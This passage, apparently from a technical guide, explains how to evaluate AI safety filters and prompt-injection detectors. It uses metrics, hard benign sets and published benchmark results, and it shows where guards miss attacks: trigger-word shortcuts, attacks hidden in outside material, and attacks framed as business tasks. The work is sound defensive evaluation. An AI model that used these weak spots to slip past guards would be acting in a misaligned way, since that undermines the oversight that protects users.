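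Some published AUROCs do use the deployed threshold, though not by design. If an evaluator calculates the area from verdicts instead of scores, the curve has a single point between its two ends, and the area is (1 + H − F)/2, which is balanced accuracy. *As easy as APC* (2021), a paper on classifying time series, gives this formula for AUROC in general. The working filter would get 0.875 this way instead of 0.96. A reader comparing two AUROCs needs to know which method each evaluator used.

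The precision-recall area averages precision over all catch rates. Its baseline is the base rate p, since a filter with uninformative scores has precision p at any threshold. A constant score thus gets 0.80 on the set with 80% harmful items and 0.02 on the set with 2%. With bell-curve scores, the working filter gets about 0.99 and 0.58. Its 0.58 is a better result than the constant score's 0.80, because it is 29 times the baseline for its set, while 0.80 only equals the baseline. Like AUROC, this area doesn't use the deployed threshold, so it can't be used to detect a threshold that blocks or allows everything.

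Researchers disagree about whether to prefer the area under the ROC curve or the precision-recall curve when harmful items are rare. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, argue that readers of ROC plots tend to misinterpret the share of negatives a classifier gets right. For example, on the set with 2% harmful items, a filter that passes 95% of benign items still makes three false blocks for every harmful item it catches. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, refute the broader claim that the precision-recall area is generally better for imbalanced data. They also show that the precision-recall area can favour improvements for groups in which positives are more common. In a safety filter test, one such group might be prompts in a language with an unusually large share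 of harmful prompts. Saito and Rehmsmeier's point about false blocks still holds, but an evaluator can make it more directly by reporting precision at the deployed threshold and a stated base rate.

Another option is to look only at the part of the ROC curve that an operator could use, by measuring the catch rate (H) at a fixed false-block rate (F), often 1%. A filter that gives every input the same score gets 0%, because the only threshold that keeps F within the limit blocks nothing. The working filter gets 56% if its scores follow a bell curve, whatever the base rate.

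This metric can differ greatly between filters with similar AUROCs. Prompt Guard is a small classifier from Meta that looks for jailbreaks and for prompt injections, which are instructions planted in material that a model reads. Meta's results for both versions appear in hipocap's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 Model Card*, a reposted copy:

| Meta's private jailbreak test, in English | AUROC | Catch rate at 1% false blocks |
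|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 1 | 0.987 | 21.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger model) | 0.998 | 97.5% |

The AUROC rose by only 0.011, while the catch rate more than quadrupled. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* credits a new training objective that penalises overconfident scores on benign prompts, and advises developers to switch to the new version. The two metrics can also rank filters differently. Among the older detectors that *PromptShield* (2025) compares with its own, Prompt Guard 1 had the highest AUROC, at 0.874, but InjecGuard caught more attacks at a 1% false-block rate, though still only 20.4%.

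A good catch rate at a 1% false-block rate doesn't prove that the deployed filter will block only 1% of benign traffic. The operator may have chosen another threshold, or the benign traffic may differ from the test set. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) reports a test in which Prompt Guard 1, at Meta's chosen threshold, caught 97.5% of jailbreaks and blocked 3.9% of benign prompts. But *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) found that the same filter wrongly flagged at least 40% of 339 harmless sentences containing words common in attacks, such as "ignore". The metric also needs many benign items. One of the two test sets has only 200, so 1% is two items, and two unusual prompts can determine the threshold.

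The table below lists the results. In the last three rows, the constant filters give every item the same score, and the working filter's scores follow a bell curve.

| Metric | Always-block | Always-allow | Working filter, 80% harmful | Working filter, 2% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 50% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Youden's J | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Lower class accuracy | 0% | 0% | 80% | 80% |
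| MCC | 0/0, set to 0 | 0/0, set to 0 | 0.63 | 0.43 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Precision-recall area | 0.80 or 0.02 | 0.80 or 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| Catch rate at 1% false blocks | 0% | 0% | 56% | 56% |

### The dispute over the best single number

Chicco and Jurman have argued for MCC in a series of papers, mainly because it is high only if four rates are all high: the catch rate, the share of benign items passed, precision, and the share of passed items that are benign. A high balanced accuracy guarantees the first two and at least one of the other two. Chicco and colleagues describe a classifier that catches 99% of positives and passes 95% of negatives, on data with 101 positives among 100,001 items. Its J is 0.94, but 5,000 of its 5,100 flags are wrong, and its MCC is 0.14.

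That is a real weakness of J. But MCC reflects precision on the test set, and Chicco and colleagues acknowledge that the share of positives in a test set is often arbitrary. The harmful share in the previous section's guard-model benchmarks ranges from 13% to 82%, so a high MCC on one of them does little to guarantee high precision in live traffic.

On test sets with mostly harmful items, the more one-sided filter can even have the higher MCC. With 800 harmful and 200 benign items, the half-blocking filter has an MCC of 0.67 and the working filter 0.63. The half-blocking filter makes fewer errors on this set, 100 against 170, but in live traffic, where most requests are benign, it would block about half of all requests. Chicco and colleagues describe a more extreme case. On 90,000 positives and 11 negatives, a classifier that labels every item positive except one of the negatives has a J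 of 0.09 and an MCC of 0.30. By the same formula, the working filter would have an MCC of only 0.02 on those data.

The paper concedes that J is better for comparing classifiers tested on different datasets and for measuring how close a classifier is to guessing. Detecting one-sided filters usually requires both, so by the paper's own reasoning MCC is the wrong choice.

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, make the case for balanced accuracy and J. They want to choose the best judge, a classifier (often a language model) that labels other models' answers, in order to compare how often those models misbehave. If a model really violates a rule in a share x of its answers, the judge will report a share

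y = Hx + F(1 − x).

A true difference of Δx between two models therefore appears as J × Δx. A judge with the working filter's rates would shrink a 10-point difference to 7.5 points, and a judge that always gives the same verdict would show no difference. In 100,000 simulated comparisons of three judges, choosing by balanced accuracy identified the best judge 75% of the time, compared with 68% for accuracy and 62% for F1. The simulation didn't include MCC. It drew both rates at random between 0 and 100%, so about half the judges were worse than guessing, which real judges rarely are.

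Collot and colleagues also compare two pairs of judges on 1,000 answers each. Their published counts make it possible to add MCC:

| | Violations caught | Wrong flags | Balanced accuracy | F1 | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A, first pair | 63 of 83 | 133 of 917 | 81% | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Judge B, first pair | 47 of 83 | 69 of 917 | 75% | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Judge A, second pair | 50 of 200 | 20 of 800 | 61% | 0.37 | 0.35 |
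| Judge B, second pair | 40 of 200 | 0 of 800 | 60% | 0.33 | 0.41 |

They consider judge A the right choice in both pairs. This is doubtful for the second pair, even for their own purpose, because J measures the size of the reported difference but not its noise. If two models violated a rule in 20% and 30% of 1,000 answers each, the expected difference would be about 1.8 standard errors with judge A and 2.1 with judge B, so judge B would detect it more reliably. As safety filters, both judges would be close to always-allow, since they miss at least three quarters of the violations. That matters far more than their ranking, and you can't tell it from a balanced accuracy of about 60%, because a filter that blocks too much could get the same score.

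Collot and colleagues also recommend choosing the threshold that maximises J, which is risky for a filter that blocks people's requests. If the scores follow bell curves, this threshold would raise the working filter's catch rate from 80% to 89% and its false-block rate from 5% to 11%. J gives each class the same total weight, so on the test set with 20 harmful and 980 benign items, one miss counts as much as 49 false blocks. Some operators might accept that ratio, but it comes from the class counts and not from any judgement about harm.

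J and balanced accuracy are the better single metrics for spotting a one-sided filter. Constant and random filters get the same known value on every mix of harmful and benign items, so a reader can recognise a useless filter without knowing the test set's mix. MCC is more useful when the test set has the same mix as live traffic, because its sensitivity to wrong blocks then reflects what users would experience. Collot and colleagues advise checking the error rates for each class as well.

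### The two numbers that rule out a one-sided filter

The catch rate and the false-block rate, measured at the deployed threshold, are enough to rule out a one-sided filter on the kind of items tested. A filter that allows nearly everything has a low catch rate, and one that blocks nearly everything has a high false-block rate. Artificial Analysis leads with F1 but also charts the catch rate against the share of safe content passed, because F1 doesn't show whether the errors are missed harmful content or blocked safe content.

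Precision and recall, which many papers report, aren't enough without the base rate. On the set with 80% harmful items, the always-block filter has a precision of 80% and a recall of 100%, which many readers would consider good. A high AUROC and a high catch rate aren't enough either, since a filter with good scores and a very low threshold has both. J and the catch rate together are enough, because subtracting J from the catch rate gives the false-block rate.

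Chicco and colleagues show that the two rates, the base rate and the number of items together determine all four confusion-matrix counts. Readers can therefore calculate the other metrics that depend on the threshold, such as precision, F1 or MCC, for any mix of traffic on which the rates hold.

The catch rate on harmful items and the block rate on benign items must be measured at the same threshold. If scores follow a bell curve, the working filter can catch 95% of harmful items at one threshold and block only 0.1% of benign items at another, but no threshold achieves both. Rough estimates are often enough. If a filter catches 16 of 20 harmful items, its true catch rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 92%. That range is too wide for comparing two good filters, but it rules out a filter that allows nearly everything.

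## Reporting results separately for harmful, benign and harmless-looking-harmful items

A catch rate and a false-block rate rule out a one-sided filter only for the kinds of items tested, and benign items vary a great deal. Most harmless requests, such as one for a soup recipe, have nothing to do with harm. Others share words or subjects with harmful requests, such as a question about how to kill a mosquito. A filter can pass every recipe and still block every question about killing anything. To detect this, an evaluator needs three groups of test items: harmful items, ordinary benign items that resemble everyday traffic, and harmless items that look harmful (a hard benign set).

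Merging the two benign groups hides whether the filter blocks all the hard benign items. Suppose 50 of 1,000 benign test items are hard, and the working filter blocks 5% of benign items, which is also 50. Those blocks could be spread evenly over all subjects, or they could be exactly the 50 hard items. The false-block rate is 5% in both cases, but in the second, someone with a legitimate question about poisons never gets an answer.

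Testing only on hard items, by contrast, overstates how often a filter blocks ordinary users. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) give this warning about their own hard benign set, which they designed to provoke false blocks rather than estimate how many a live system would make.

### The NotInject study

Filters that look for prompt injections often react to single words such as "ignore". Li and Liu built a set of hard benign examples called NotInject to measure this. They compared word frequencies in collections of attacks and ordinary requests, and picked out words that ranked much higher among the attacks. They then used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to remove words that didn't seem typical of attacks. Three people with security expertise rated how often each remaining word appears in attacks, on a scale from 1 to 5, and Li and Liu kept the words with an average above 3.

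GPT-4o-mini used the remaining 113 trigger words to write 339 harmless sentences, 113 with one trigger word, 113 with two and 113 with three. The sentences include everyday questions, technical queries, fiction and text in languages such as Chinese and Russian. GPT-4o-mini checked them for anything that could work as an attack, and then people reviewed them.

Li and Liu tested nine systems on attacks, ordinary benign items and NotInject. The last two rows of this table add the constant filters.

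| System | Attacks caught | Ordinary benign passed | NotInject passed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 1 | 97.1% | 26.8% | 0.9% | 41.6% |
| Deepset | 91.5% | 34.1% | 5.3% | 43.6% |
| Fmops | 93.5% | 34.6% | 5.6% | 44.6% |
| Llama 2 chat | 31.1% | 61.0% | 76.4% | 56.2% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 48.6% | 86.2% | 56.6% | 63.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 28.3% | 95.2% | 99.7% | 74.4% |
| Lakera Guard | 53.2% | 90.9% | 87.6% | 77.2% |
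| InjecGuard | 77.4% | 85.7% | 87.3% | 83.5% |
| GPT-4o | 79.1% | 90.8% | 86.7% | 85.5% |
| Always-block | 100% | 0% | 0% | 33.3% |
| Always-allow | 0% | 100% | 100% | 66.7% |

Prompt Guard 1 had the highest catch rate but was close to an always-block filter. It blocked 97.1% of attacks and 99.1% of the NotInject sentences, passing only three of 339. If an item contained the trigger words used in NotInject, a block from Prompt Guard 1 was no evidence of an attack.

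The result for ordinary benign items is harder to interpret. Prompt Guard 1 blocked 73% of them here but only 3.9% of benign prompts in *CYBERSECEVAL 3*. One possible reason is that the two evaluations differed in whether they counted the model's "injection" label as a block, since counting it raises the block rate. According to *Prompt Guard 2*, a page in Mozilla.ai's documentation, the first version had this separate label and Meta dropped it in the second.

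Llama Guard 3 came close to allowing everything. Meta trained it to recognise general harmful content, but Li and Liu prompted it to look for injections instead. It passed 95% of ordinary benign items and 99.7% of NotInject but caught only 28% of attacks. Its average is still 74%, because two of the three numbers in the average rise when a filter passes more items. A filter that allows everything averages 66.7%, higher than five of the nine systems.

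NotInject contains only benign items, so a filter that allows everything would pass all of them. The set therefore has no 50% baseline for random guessing, although Li and Liu use one when they describe ProtectAI's 56.6% as close to random. That score means little without ProtectAI's catch rate on harmful items.

Li and Liu's own filter, InjecGuard, scored 20 percentage points higher on average than ProtectAI, the best open-source rival. In their abstract, Li and Liu describe this as a 30.8% improvement over the best existing model, but that figure is relative to ProtectAI's average, and GPT-4o did better than InjecGuard. The gain is 30.4% in the final version of the study, which Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) published as *PIGuard*. InjecGuard's training data included harmless sentences that GPT-4o-mini had written around trigger words, much as it had for NotInject. This probably makes NotInject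 easier for InjecGuard than other hard benign items would be.

These results date from 2024, and Prompt Guard 2 does far better on NotInject. Mozilla.ai measured a false-block rate of 3.16% on NotInject and a catch rate of 97.3% on Gandalf, a collection of attacks. The NotInject figure apparently covers only part of the set, since no whole number of blocks out of 339 gives 3.16%. On another collection, from the company deepset, the filter's F1 was only 0.24. The filter seems to make few false blocks, so the low F1 probably reflects a low catch rate, which would be about 13% if every block was correct. Prompt Guard 2 therefore no longer blocks almost everything, but it may allow almost all attacks of some kinds.

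General-purpose language models also do well on NotInject when prompted to act as detectors. In *CourtGuard* (2025), detectors built on Llama and Phi models all allowed more than 90% of the sentences, and those built on Phi allowed 99.1%.

### Hard benign sets since NotInject

A filter that does well on NotInject can still block other harmless items. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes a filter based on text patterns that blocked only three of NotInject's 339 sentences. Adding one new detector raised this to 13, which the developer could see only by rerunning the set. With or without that detector, the filter wrongly blocked 31.8% of the harmless tasks in AgentHarm, a benchmark for AI agents.

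Shire and Kim's hard benign set has 1,472 prompts on subjects such as computer security and the instructions developers give to chatbots. Of these, 872 come from public collections, and writers following fixed guidelines produced the other 600. Shire checked the labels of 200 prompts and confirmed 197 as benign. A second annotator, who couldn't see those labels or any filter's verdicts, agreed on 199 of the 200.

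A detector with an F1 above 0.98 on the main test set still blocked about a third of the prompts from public collections. Wrong labels can't explain this, because only 1.5% of the checked prompts were doubtful. Shire and Kim tried every threshold for three types of detector, and none gave both an F1 of at least 0.95 and a false-block rate of at most 10% on these prompts, which points to a separation fault.

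Adding harmless prompts with attack-like wording to the training data nearly eliminated false blocks on the 600 prompts written for the benchmark, but most false blocks on the prompts from public collections remained. A developer who writes both the extra training examples and the hard benign set is therefore likely to overestimate the improvement.

PHTest is a hard benign set for general safety filters and contains questions such as how to kill a mosquito. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, tested 13 guard models on it and on six datasets with both harmful and benign items. Some of their results are:

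| Guard model | Average F1 on six mixed datasets | PHTest passed |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 27B | 36 | 98% |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 70 | 28% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 76 | 93% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 83 | 80% |
| WildGuard | 85 | 77% |
| LLaDA-Guard | 85 | 88% |

Granite Guardian 2B and Llama Guard 4 are only six points apart on F1, but Granite Guardian 2B blocks 72% of these harmless questions and Llama Guard 4 blocks 7%. ShieldGemma 27B has the best pass rate in the study, but its F1 is only 36, which, with so few false blocks, suggests that it misses most harmful items. An evaluator who saw only the F1 scores might rightly reject ShieldGemma but accept Granite Guardian 2B, while one who saw only the PHTest results would choose ShieldGemma. LLaDA-Guard, which does well on both measures, is Lek and colleagues' own model.

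### LatchBio's biosecurity test

A 2026 test by LatchBio, a company that makes software for biologists, shows how much the choice of subject matters. *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* reports how six guard models judged 33 threats and 40 routine research tasks. The threats included disguised pathogen genomes and attempts to evade the checks that DNA manufacturers run on orders. LatchBio put each task's data files, such as DNA sequences, into the prompt, ran each guard three times per task and used the majority verdict. It gave a written biosecurity policy to the two guards that accept one, and the other four used their own categories of harm.

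With this mix, the always-allow filter is right on 40 of 73 tasks, or 55%. The always-block filter is right on 33, or 45%, and has an F1 of 0.62. The table compares them with five of the guards. Some counts are derived from LatchBio's percentages, and WildGuard's catch count from its overall score.

| Guard | Threats caught (of 33) | Routine tasks blocked (of 40) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 25 (76%) | 22 (55%) | 59% |
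| WildGuard | 11 (33%) | 11 (28%) | 55% |
| Shieldstral at its most accurate threshold | 0 | 0 | 55% |
| Nemotron | 3 (9%) | 5 (13%) | 52% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 8 (24%) | 11 (28%) | 51% |
| Always-allow | 0 | 0 | 55% |
| Always-block | 33 (100%) | 40 (100%) | 45% |

Qwen3Guard, the sixth guard, blocked 14 routine tasks.

Llama Guard 4 has the best accuracy, 58% according to LatchBio. It blocked three quarters of the threats but also more than half of the routine tasks. Its F1 is 0.625, compared with 0.623 for a filter that blocks everything. Its block rate was 21 percentage points higher for threats than for routine tasks, but on 73 tasks that difference is less than two standard errors, so chance could explain it.

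The categories Llama Guard 4 assigned when it blocked prompts cast further doubt on its catch rate. It applied its weapons category 34 times to legitimate research and three times to threats. It caught the threats mostly under "Code Interpreter Abuse", apparently because the prompts contained scripts and sequence files. It might miss the same threats in a prompt without files.

LatchBio reports an overall score of roughly 28% for Nemotron, which is inconsistent with the rates it reports for each class. At those rates, Nemotron correctly accepted 35 of 40 routine tasks (88%) and caught three of 33 threats (9%), so it was right on 38 of 73 items, or 52%. A score of 28% would mean about 20 correct verdicts, fewer than Nemotron got on the routine tasks alone.

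Shieldstral, a classifier from Mistral, outputs a score, and the developer chooses the threshold. On this test, the most accurate threshold allows everything, so anyone who tuned the filter for accuracy would deploy one that blocks nothing. At the most aggressive threshold that LatchBio describes, Shieldstral caught 24% of threats and blocked more than half of the routine tasks. Its AUROC was 0.41, meaning that a random threat scored higher than a random routine task only 41% of the time.

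With so few tasks, Shieldstral's AUROC of 0.41 is within about one and a half standard errors of 0.5. Its scores may therefore not distinguish threats from routine tasks at all, rather than being in the wrong order as LatchBio concludes. LatchBio also says that Shieldstral scores 0% at its worst threshold, which would require it to pass every threat and block every routine task. That is possible only if every routine task outscores every threat, in which case the AUROC would be 0, not 0.41.

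Some of LatchBio's routine tasks are hard benign items, harmless research that looks alarming. Five of the six guards blocked a toolkit for engineering *Salmonella* and a project to control malaria by altering mosquitoes, and four blocked a diagnostic test for Ebola. Many of the threats, meanwhile, were written to look harmless. This combination makes the test harder than what most filters face in ordinary use. The test also has no ordinary benign group. Llama Guard 4 blocked only 7% of PHTest, so its 55% block rate here doesn't show that it blocks too much in general, but it is a reason for a biology company not to rely on the PHTest result.

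### Slices

A slice is a part of a test set or of live traffic whose items share a feature, such as a subject, a language or a length. A filter can be one-sided on every slice and still have good totals. Suppose a filter blocks everything about biology and allows everything else, and the test set contains these items:

| | Harmful items blocked | Benign items blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 800 of 800 | 50 of 50 |
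| Other subjects | 0 of 200 | 0 of 950 |
| Total | 800 of 1,000 (80%) | 50 of 1,000 (5%) |

These rates are the same as the working filter's and give a Youden's J of 0.75. But J is 0 on each slice, because the filter recognises only biology, blocking every biology item and allowing every other item. The evaluator can see this only because the test includes benign biology items. Without them, the results would show a perfect catch rate on biology and a false-block rate of 0%.

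Real filters are rarely this extreme, but their results can differ greatly between subjects. DistilBERT, one of the small classifiers that Shire and Kim trained, caught only 43.5% of attacks in prompts about code but nearly all attacks in prompts about other subjects. A simpler detector based on word frequencies blocked 25% of harmless legal prompts, although its catch rate did not drop. Neither problem would be obvious from an average over all subjects.

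The type of attack can matter even more. Li and Liu took their attacks from two collections, PINT and BIPIA. BIPIA's attacks are hidden in outside material such as web pages and documents. ProtectAI v2 caught 88.5% of the PINT attacks and 8.7% of the BIPIA attacks. Lakera Guard, whose maker also created PINT, caught 96.4% and 12.0%. Each filter's average catch rate, about 50%, doesn't describe its performance on either type.

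Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M* model card reports that the smaller version of the filter has an AUROC of 0.995 in English and 0.942 on a multilingual test. The larger version, which Meta trained on attacks in several languages, scores 0.995 on the multilingual test. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* suggests the smaller version for developers who have limited computing resources and focus only on English text.

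It is also useful to report results separately for published attacks, which a filter's developers may have used in training, and new ones. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 newly written prompts. Qwen3Guard had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but its accuracy on the new ones was only 33.8%. Young suggests that the model may have seen some of the public prompts in training, though the study can't prove this.

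The accuracies are hard to compare because the two sets have different mixes of harmful and benign prompts. The public set has 500 benign prompts and the new set has only 10, so a filter that allows everything would be 38% accurate on the public set and 7% accurate on the new one. Qwen3Guard's catch rate, the share of harmful prompts it flags, is a better guide. Young's published figures imply that this was about 90% on the public prompts and between 29% and 36% on the new ones, so its performance did decline.

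The accuracy of Llama Guard 3's 8B version fell from 51.1% on the public prompts to 24.8% on the new ones, but it missed most attacks in both sets. It caught about 21% or 22% of attacks in the public set and between 19% and 27% in the new set. The public set's many benign prompts had raised its overall accuracy, which partly hid how many attacks it missed.

Some of the new prompts also have doubtful labels. One of Young's examples is a question about which household chemicals people should never mix. It belongs to a category of ten borderline prompts, and the published error rates imply that Young counted nearly all of them as harmful. A guard that allows this question has arguably made no mistake. It is harder to dismiss the finding that the best of the ten guards caught only a quarter of the 28 prompts that presented an attack as ordinary business, such as a security test. It is worth reading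 every item in sets this small before blaming the filter.

### Counting items without a verdict

A guard model sometimes gives no usable verdict on an item because it returns a refusal, produces output that the software can't read, or doesn't respond. A live system's code determines what happens to such items. Leaving them out of the count in a test distorts both rates if harmful items lack verdicts more often than benign ones.

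*BioFirewall* (Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026) shows how large the distortion can be. Ali and colleagues asked three of Anthropic's models to judge 844 protein sequences, of which 482 were toxins used as safe stand-ins for more dangerous agents and 362 were harmless. Claude Opus 4.8 declined to judge 368 of the toxins but only 24 of the harmless sequences. Claude Sonnet 5 declined to judge 399 toxins and 136 harmless sequences. The table gives each model's catch rate and false-block rate. The first two columns are from the paper, and the third is calculated from its counts.

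| Model | Refusals left out | Refusals counted as blocks | Refusals counted as passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28% / 1.5% | 83% / 8% | 7% / 1.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2% / 0% | 83% / 38% | 0.4% / 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% / 0.3% | 0% / 0.3% | 0% / 0.3% |

Sonnet looks like an always-allow filter if refusals are left out, and like a filter that blocks too much if they count as blocks. Ali and colleagues point out that a refusal is a response to policy and doesn't show that the model assessed the sequence, which is a good reason not to credit the model with understanding proteins. But 83% and 38% are the rates that matter to an operator whose system blocks an item whenever the model refuses. Those rates could change without warning if the provider changed what the model refuses.

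Haiku gave a verdict on every sequence and passed all 482 toxins. It blocked only one sequence, a harmless one containing two letters that it wrongly considered invalid. Its explanations would not have aroused suspicion. It gave 727 different reasons for its 844 verdicts, counted parts of the individual protein, and often mistook toxins for defensins, which are harmless proteins with a similar structure.

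Technical failures can also affect the results. On a smaller set of 200 sequences, Ali and colleagues captured no response from DeepSeek-v4-flash for 65. The model caught 78% of the toxins for which it returned a verdict, but 54% of all toxins if missing verdicts count as passes. They therefore report refusals, missing responses, technical failures and verdicts separately.

Young's study has a similar ambiguity. It reports a catch rate of 49.9% for Granite Guardian 3.2-5B, a guard model from IBM, but also reports that the model allowed only 12.5% of harmful prompts. The other 38% probably produced no readable verdict, since the model sometimes answered the request instead of judging it. Its catch rate would then be 50% if missing verdicts count as passes, 80% if they are left out, and 88% if they count as blocks. The corresponding false-block rates would be 26%, 28% and 34%.

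A fair test treats a missing verdict the way the live system will, and reports how many verdicts are missing in each group. These counts can also reveal a fault that the rates don't show. In LatchBio's test, long DNA sequences sometimes made WildGuard repeat the same line or write invented DNA, which suggests that it is unsuitable for such inputs whatever its score.

### A model results table

The following table shows one way to report these results. The counts are invented, but the totals for harmful and ordinary benign items match the working filter's rates. All rows use the same threshold. The live system blocks any item without a verdict, so the last column counts those items as blocked.

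Overall, the filter blocks 40% of hard benign items, far more than its 5% false-block rate on ordinary items would suggest. Outside English, it blocks 65% of harmful items and 55% of hard benign ones, so it barely distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones that look similar. A constant filter would have the same block rate in every row.

| Group | Items | Blocked | Passed | No verdict | Block rate in live system |
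|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmful** | 1,000 | 785 | 200 | 15 | 80% |
| English | 600 | 535 | 60 | 5 | 90% |
| Other languages | 400 | 250 | 140 | 10 | 65% |
| **Ordinary benign** | 1,000 | 48 | 950 | 2 | 5% |
| English | 600 | 17 | 582 | 1 | 3% |
| Other languages | 400 | 31 | 368 | 1 | 8% |
| **Hard benign** | 500 | 195 | 300 | 5 | 40% |
| English | 300 | 88 | 210 | 2 | 30% |
| Other languages | 200 | 107 | 90 | 3 | 55% |

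## How filters come to treat everything alike

Some filters block the same share of every group of items because they never learned to recognise harm. Others worked until a developer fine-tuned them, introduced a bug in the surrounding code, or replaced the model whose activations they use. The fix depends on the cause. Correcting a swapped label takes one line of code, while a classifier that learned nothing has to be retrained.

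### Imbalanced training data

Developers usually train a classifier to minimise log loss, which is large when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability. Suppose a share p of the training items are harmful, and the classifier outputs the same probability of harm, q, for every item. Its average loss is

L(q) = −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q),

which is lowest at q = p. A classifier that has learned how common harmful items are, and nothing else, therefore does best by giving every item the probability p. If p is below 0.5 and the developer leaves the threshold at the usual 0.5, the filter allows everything.

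Li and Liu trained InjecGuard, their filter for prompt injections, on 61,089 benign texts and 15,666 attacks. Attacks make up 20.4% of the total (15,666/76,755), so a classifier that had learned only the class shares would give every text a 20.4% chance of being an attack. Any threshold would then make it either block every text or pass every text. It would block them all at a threshold of 0.2 and pass them all at 0.5, where it would be right 79.6% of the time on data with this mix.

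InjecGuard did learn to tell attacks from harmless texts, so a ratio of four to one doesn't ruin a filter by itself. But imbalance also raises the amount of evidence that a working classifier needs before it blocks anything. By Bayes' rule,

odds of harm = p/(1 − p) × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is how many times more common the item's features are among harmful items than among benign ones. To reach a probability of 0.5, a text in InjecGuard's training mix needs a likelihood ratio of 3.9. If only 1% of the training items were harmful, it would need 99.

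How much this matters depends on how well the classifier separates the two groups. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width and the classifier outputs accurate probabilities, then at a threshold of 0.5

catch rate = Φ(d′/2 − ln k / d′)  and  false-block rate = Φ(−d′/2 − ln k / d′),

where k = (1 − p)/p and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. The table compares the working filter's separation, d′ = 2.49, with a weaker classifier's.

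| Harmful share of training items | Weak classifier (d′ = 1): caught / benign blocked | Working filter's separation: caught / benign blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 69% / 31% | 89% / 11% |
| 20.4% | 19% / 3% | 76% / 4% |
| 1% | 0.002% / almost 0% | 27% / 0.1% |

With 1% harmful items, the weak classifier allows almost everything, although its scores contain useful information. The fault is in the threshold, so lowering it fixes the problem. An obvious choice is p itself, because the probability of harm exceeds p exactly when the evidence favours harm. *Correcting Class Imbalance in Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Tabular Classification* (2026) tried this with TabPFN, a model that classifies rows of data tables. In the example it shows, with 500 training items and a rare class of 5%, 10%, 20% or 50%, balanced accuracy always peaked at a threshold close to the rare class's share. If scores follow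 bell curves, p is the same threshold that Collot and colleagues recommend, so it would also make the working filter block 11% of benign items.

Imbalance also affects training, because a classifier learns from many small corrections and most of these come from the larger class. According to research cited in *A Theoretical and Empirical Taxonomy of Imbalance in Binary Classification* (2026), this can make a model worse at the rare class early in training, before it has learned to recognise that class. If training stalls at that stage, the resulting filter gives the majority verdict.

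Training can stall by chance. *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT* (2020) examined why training the same model on the same data sometimes fails when only the random seed changes. It traced the failures to vanishing gradients, where the corrections made during training become too small to change the model, and ruled out two common explanations, small datasets and the loss of earlier knowledge. The same code and data can therefore produce a working filter in one run and a useless one in the next.

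Filters that sort harm into categories can also fail to tell very rare categories apart. *Optimal Representations for Generalized Contrastive Learning with Imbalanced Datasets* (2026) proves, for one family of training methods with at least three classes, that the network represents the rare classes identically once they fall below a certain share of the data, an effect called "minority collapse". Such a filter might still separate harmful from benign items, but an operator who wants to block only some categories of harm couldn't rely on its labels.

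### Shortcuts from single words

A classifier can also learn a rule that works on its training data and fails elsewhere. Suppose a word is ten times as common in attacks as in benign texts. In InjecGuard's training mix, the odds that a text is an attack are 0.256. If the text contains the word, the odds rise to 2.56, a probability of 72%. A classifier that relied only on this word would therefore block every text containing it, and most of those blocks would be correct on the training data.

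When a filter learns to rely on trigger words, machine learning researchers call it shortcut learning. The filter then blocks almost everything in any slice where all the items contain such words, as Prompt Guard 1 did on NotInject. It can also allow almost all attacks that avoid those words.

To illustrate the problem, Li and Liu gave ProtectAI v2 a harmless question about whether to ignore a warning in some code. The filter classified it as an injection, and its attention weights, which indicate how strongly a model draws on each word, were extremely high for "ignore". Attention weights are only a rough guide to what caused a classification. A more direct test is to give the filter the suspicious word alone.

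Li and Liu did this for every token (a word or word fragment) in their filter's vocabulary. They first trained the filter in the ordinary way, then gave it each token as a complete input. A single token can't contain an attack, so any token that the filter flagged pointed to a shortcut. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 1,000 harmless sentences using random combinations of one, two or three flagged tokens, and a language model checked them for harmful content. Li and Liu added the sentences to the training data, labelled as benign, and retrained the filter from scratch.

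The recheck tolerates mistakes. If it wrongly flags a word such as "book", the result is a harmless sentence about books with a correct label. But the recheck can't find every shortcut, because a filter might react to a phrase or a file format even if it accepts each token separately.

This table shows how the filter changed at each stage. One catch rate, 74.8%, is calculated from the published average.

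| Training | NotInject passed | Ordinary benign passed | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | 75.2% | 78.5% | 70.2% |
| With 435 added attacks in formats such as CSV and email | 64.3% | 81.4% | 76.0% |
| With the harmless sentences too, continuing from the trained filter | 68.1% | 82.1% | 74.8% |
| With the harmless sentences too, retrained from scratch | 87.3% | 85.7% | 77.4% |

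The 435 added attacks were 0.6% of the final training data, but they lowered the share of NotInject that the filter passed by 11 percentage points. A developer who saw only the other two columns would have thought adding the attacks clearly improved the filter. Retraining from scratch with the harmless sentences recovered more than the 11 points lost, while continuing the earlier training recovered only four. Once a filter has learned a shortcut, a few counterexamples may not remove it.

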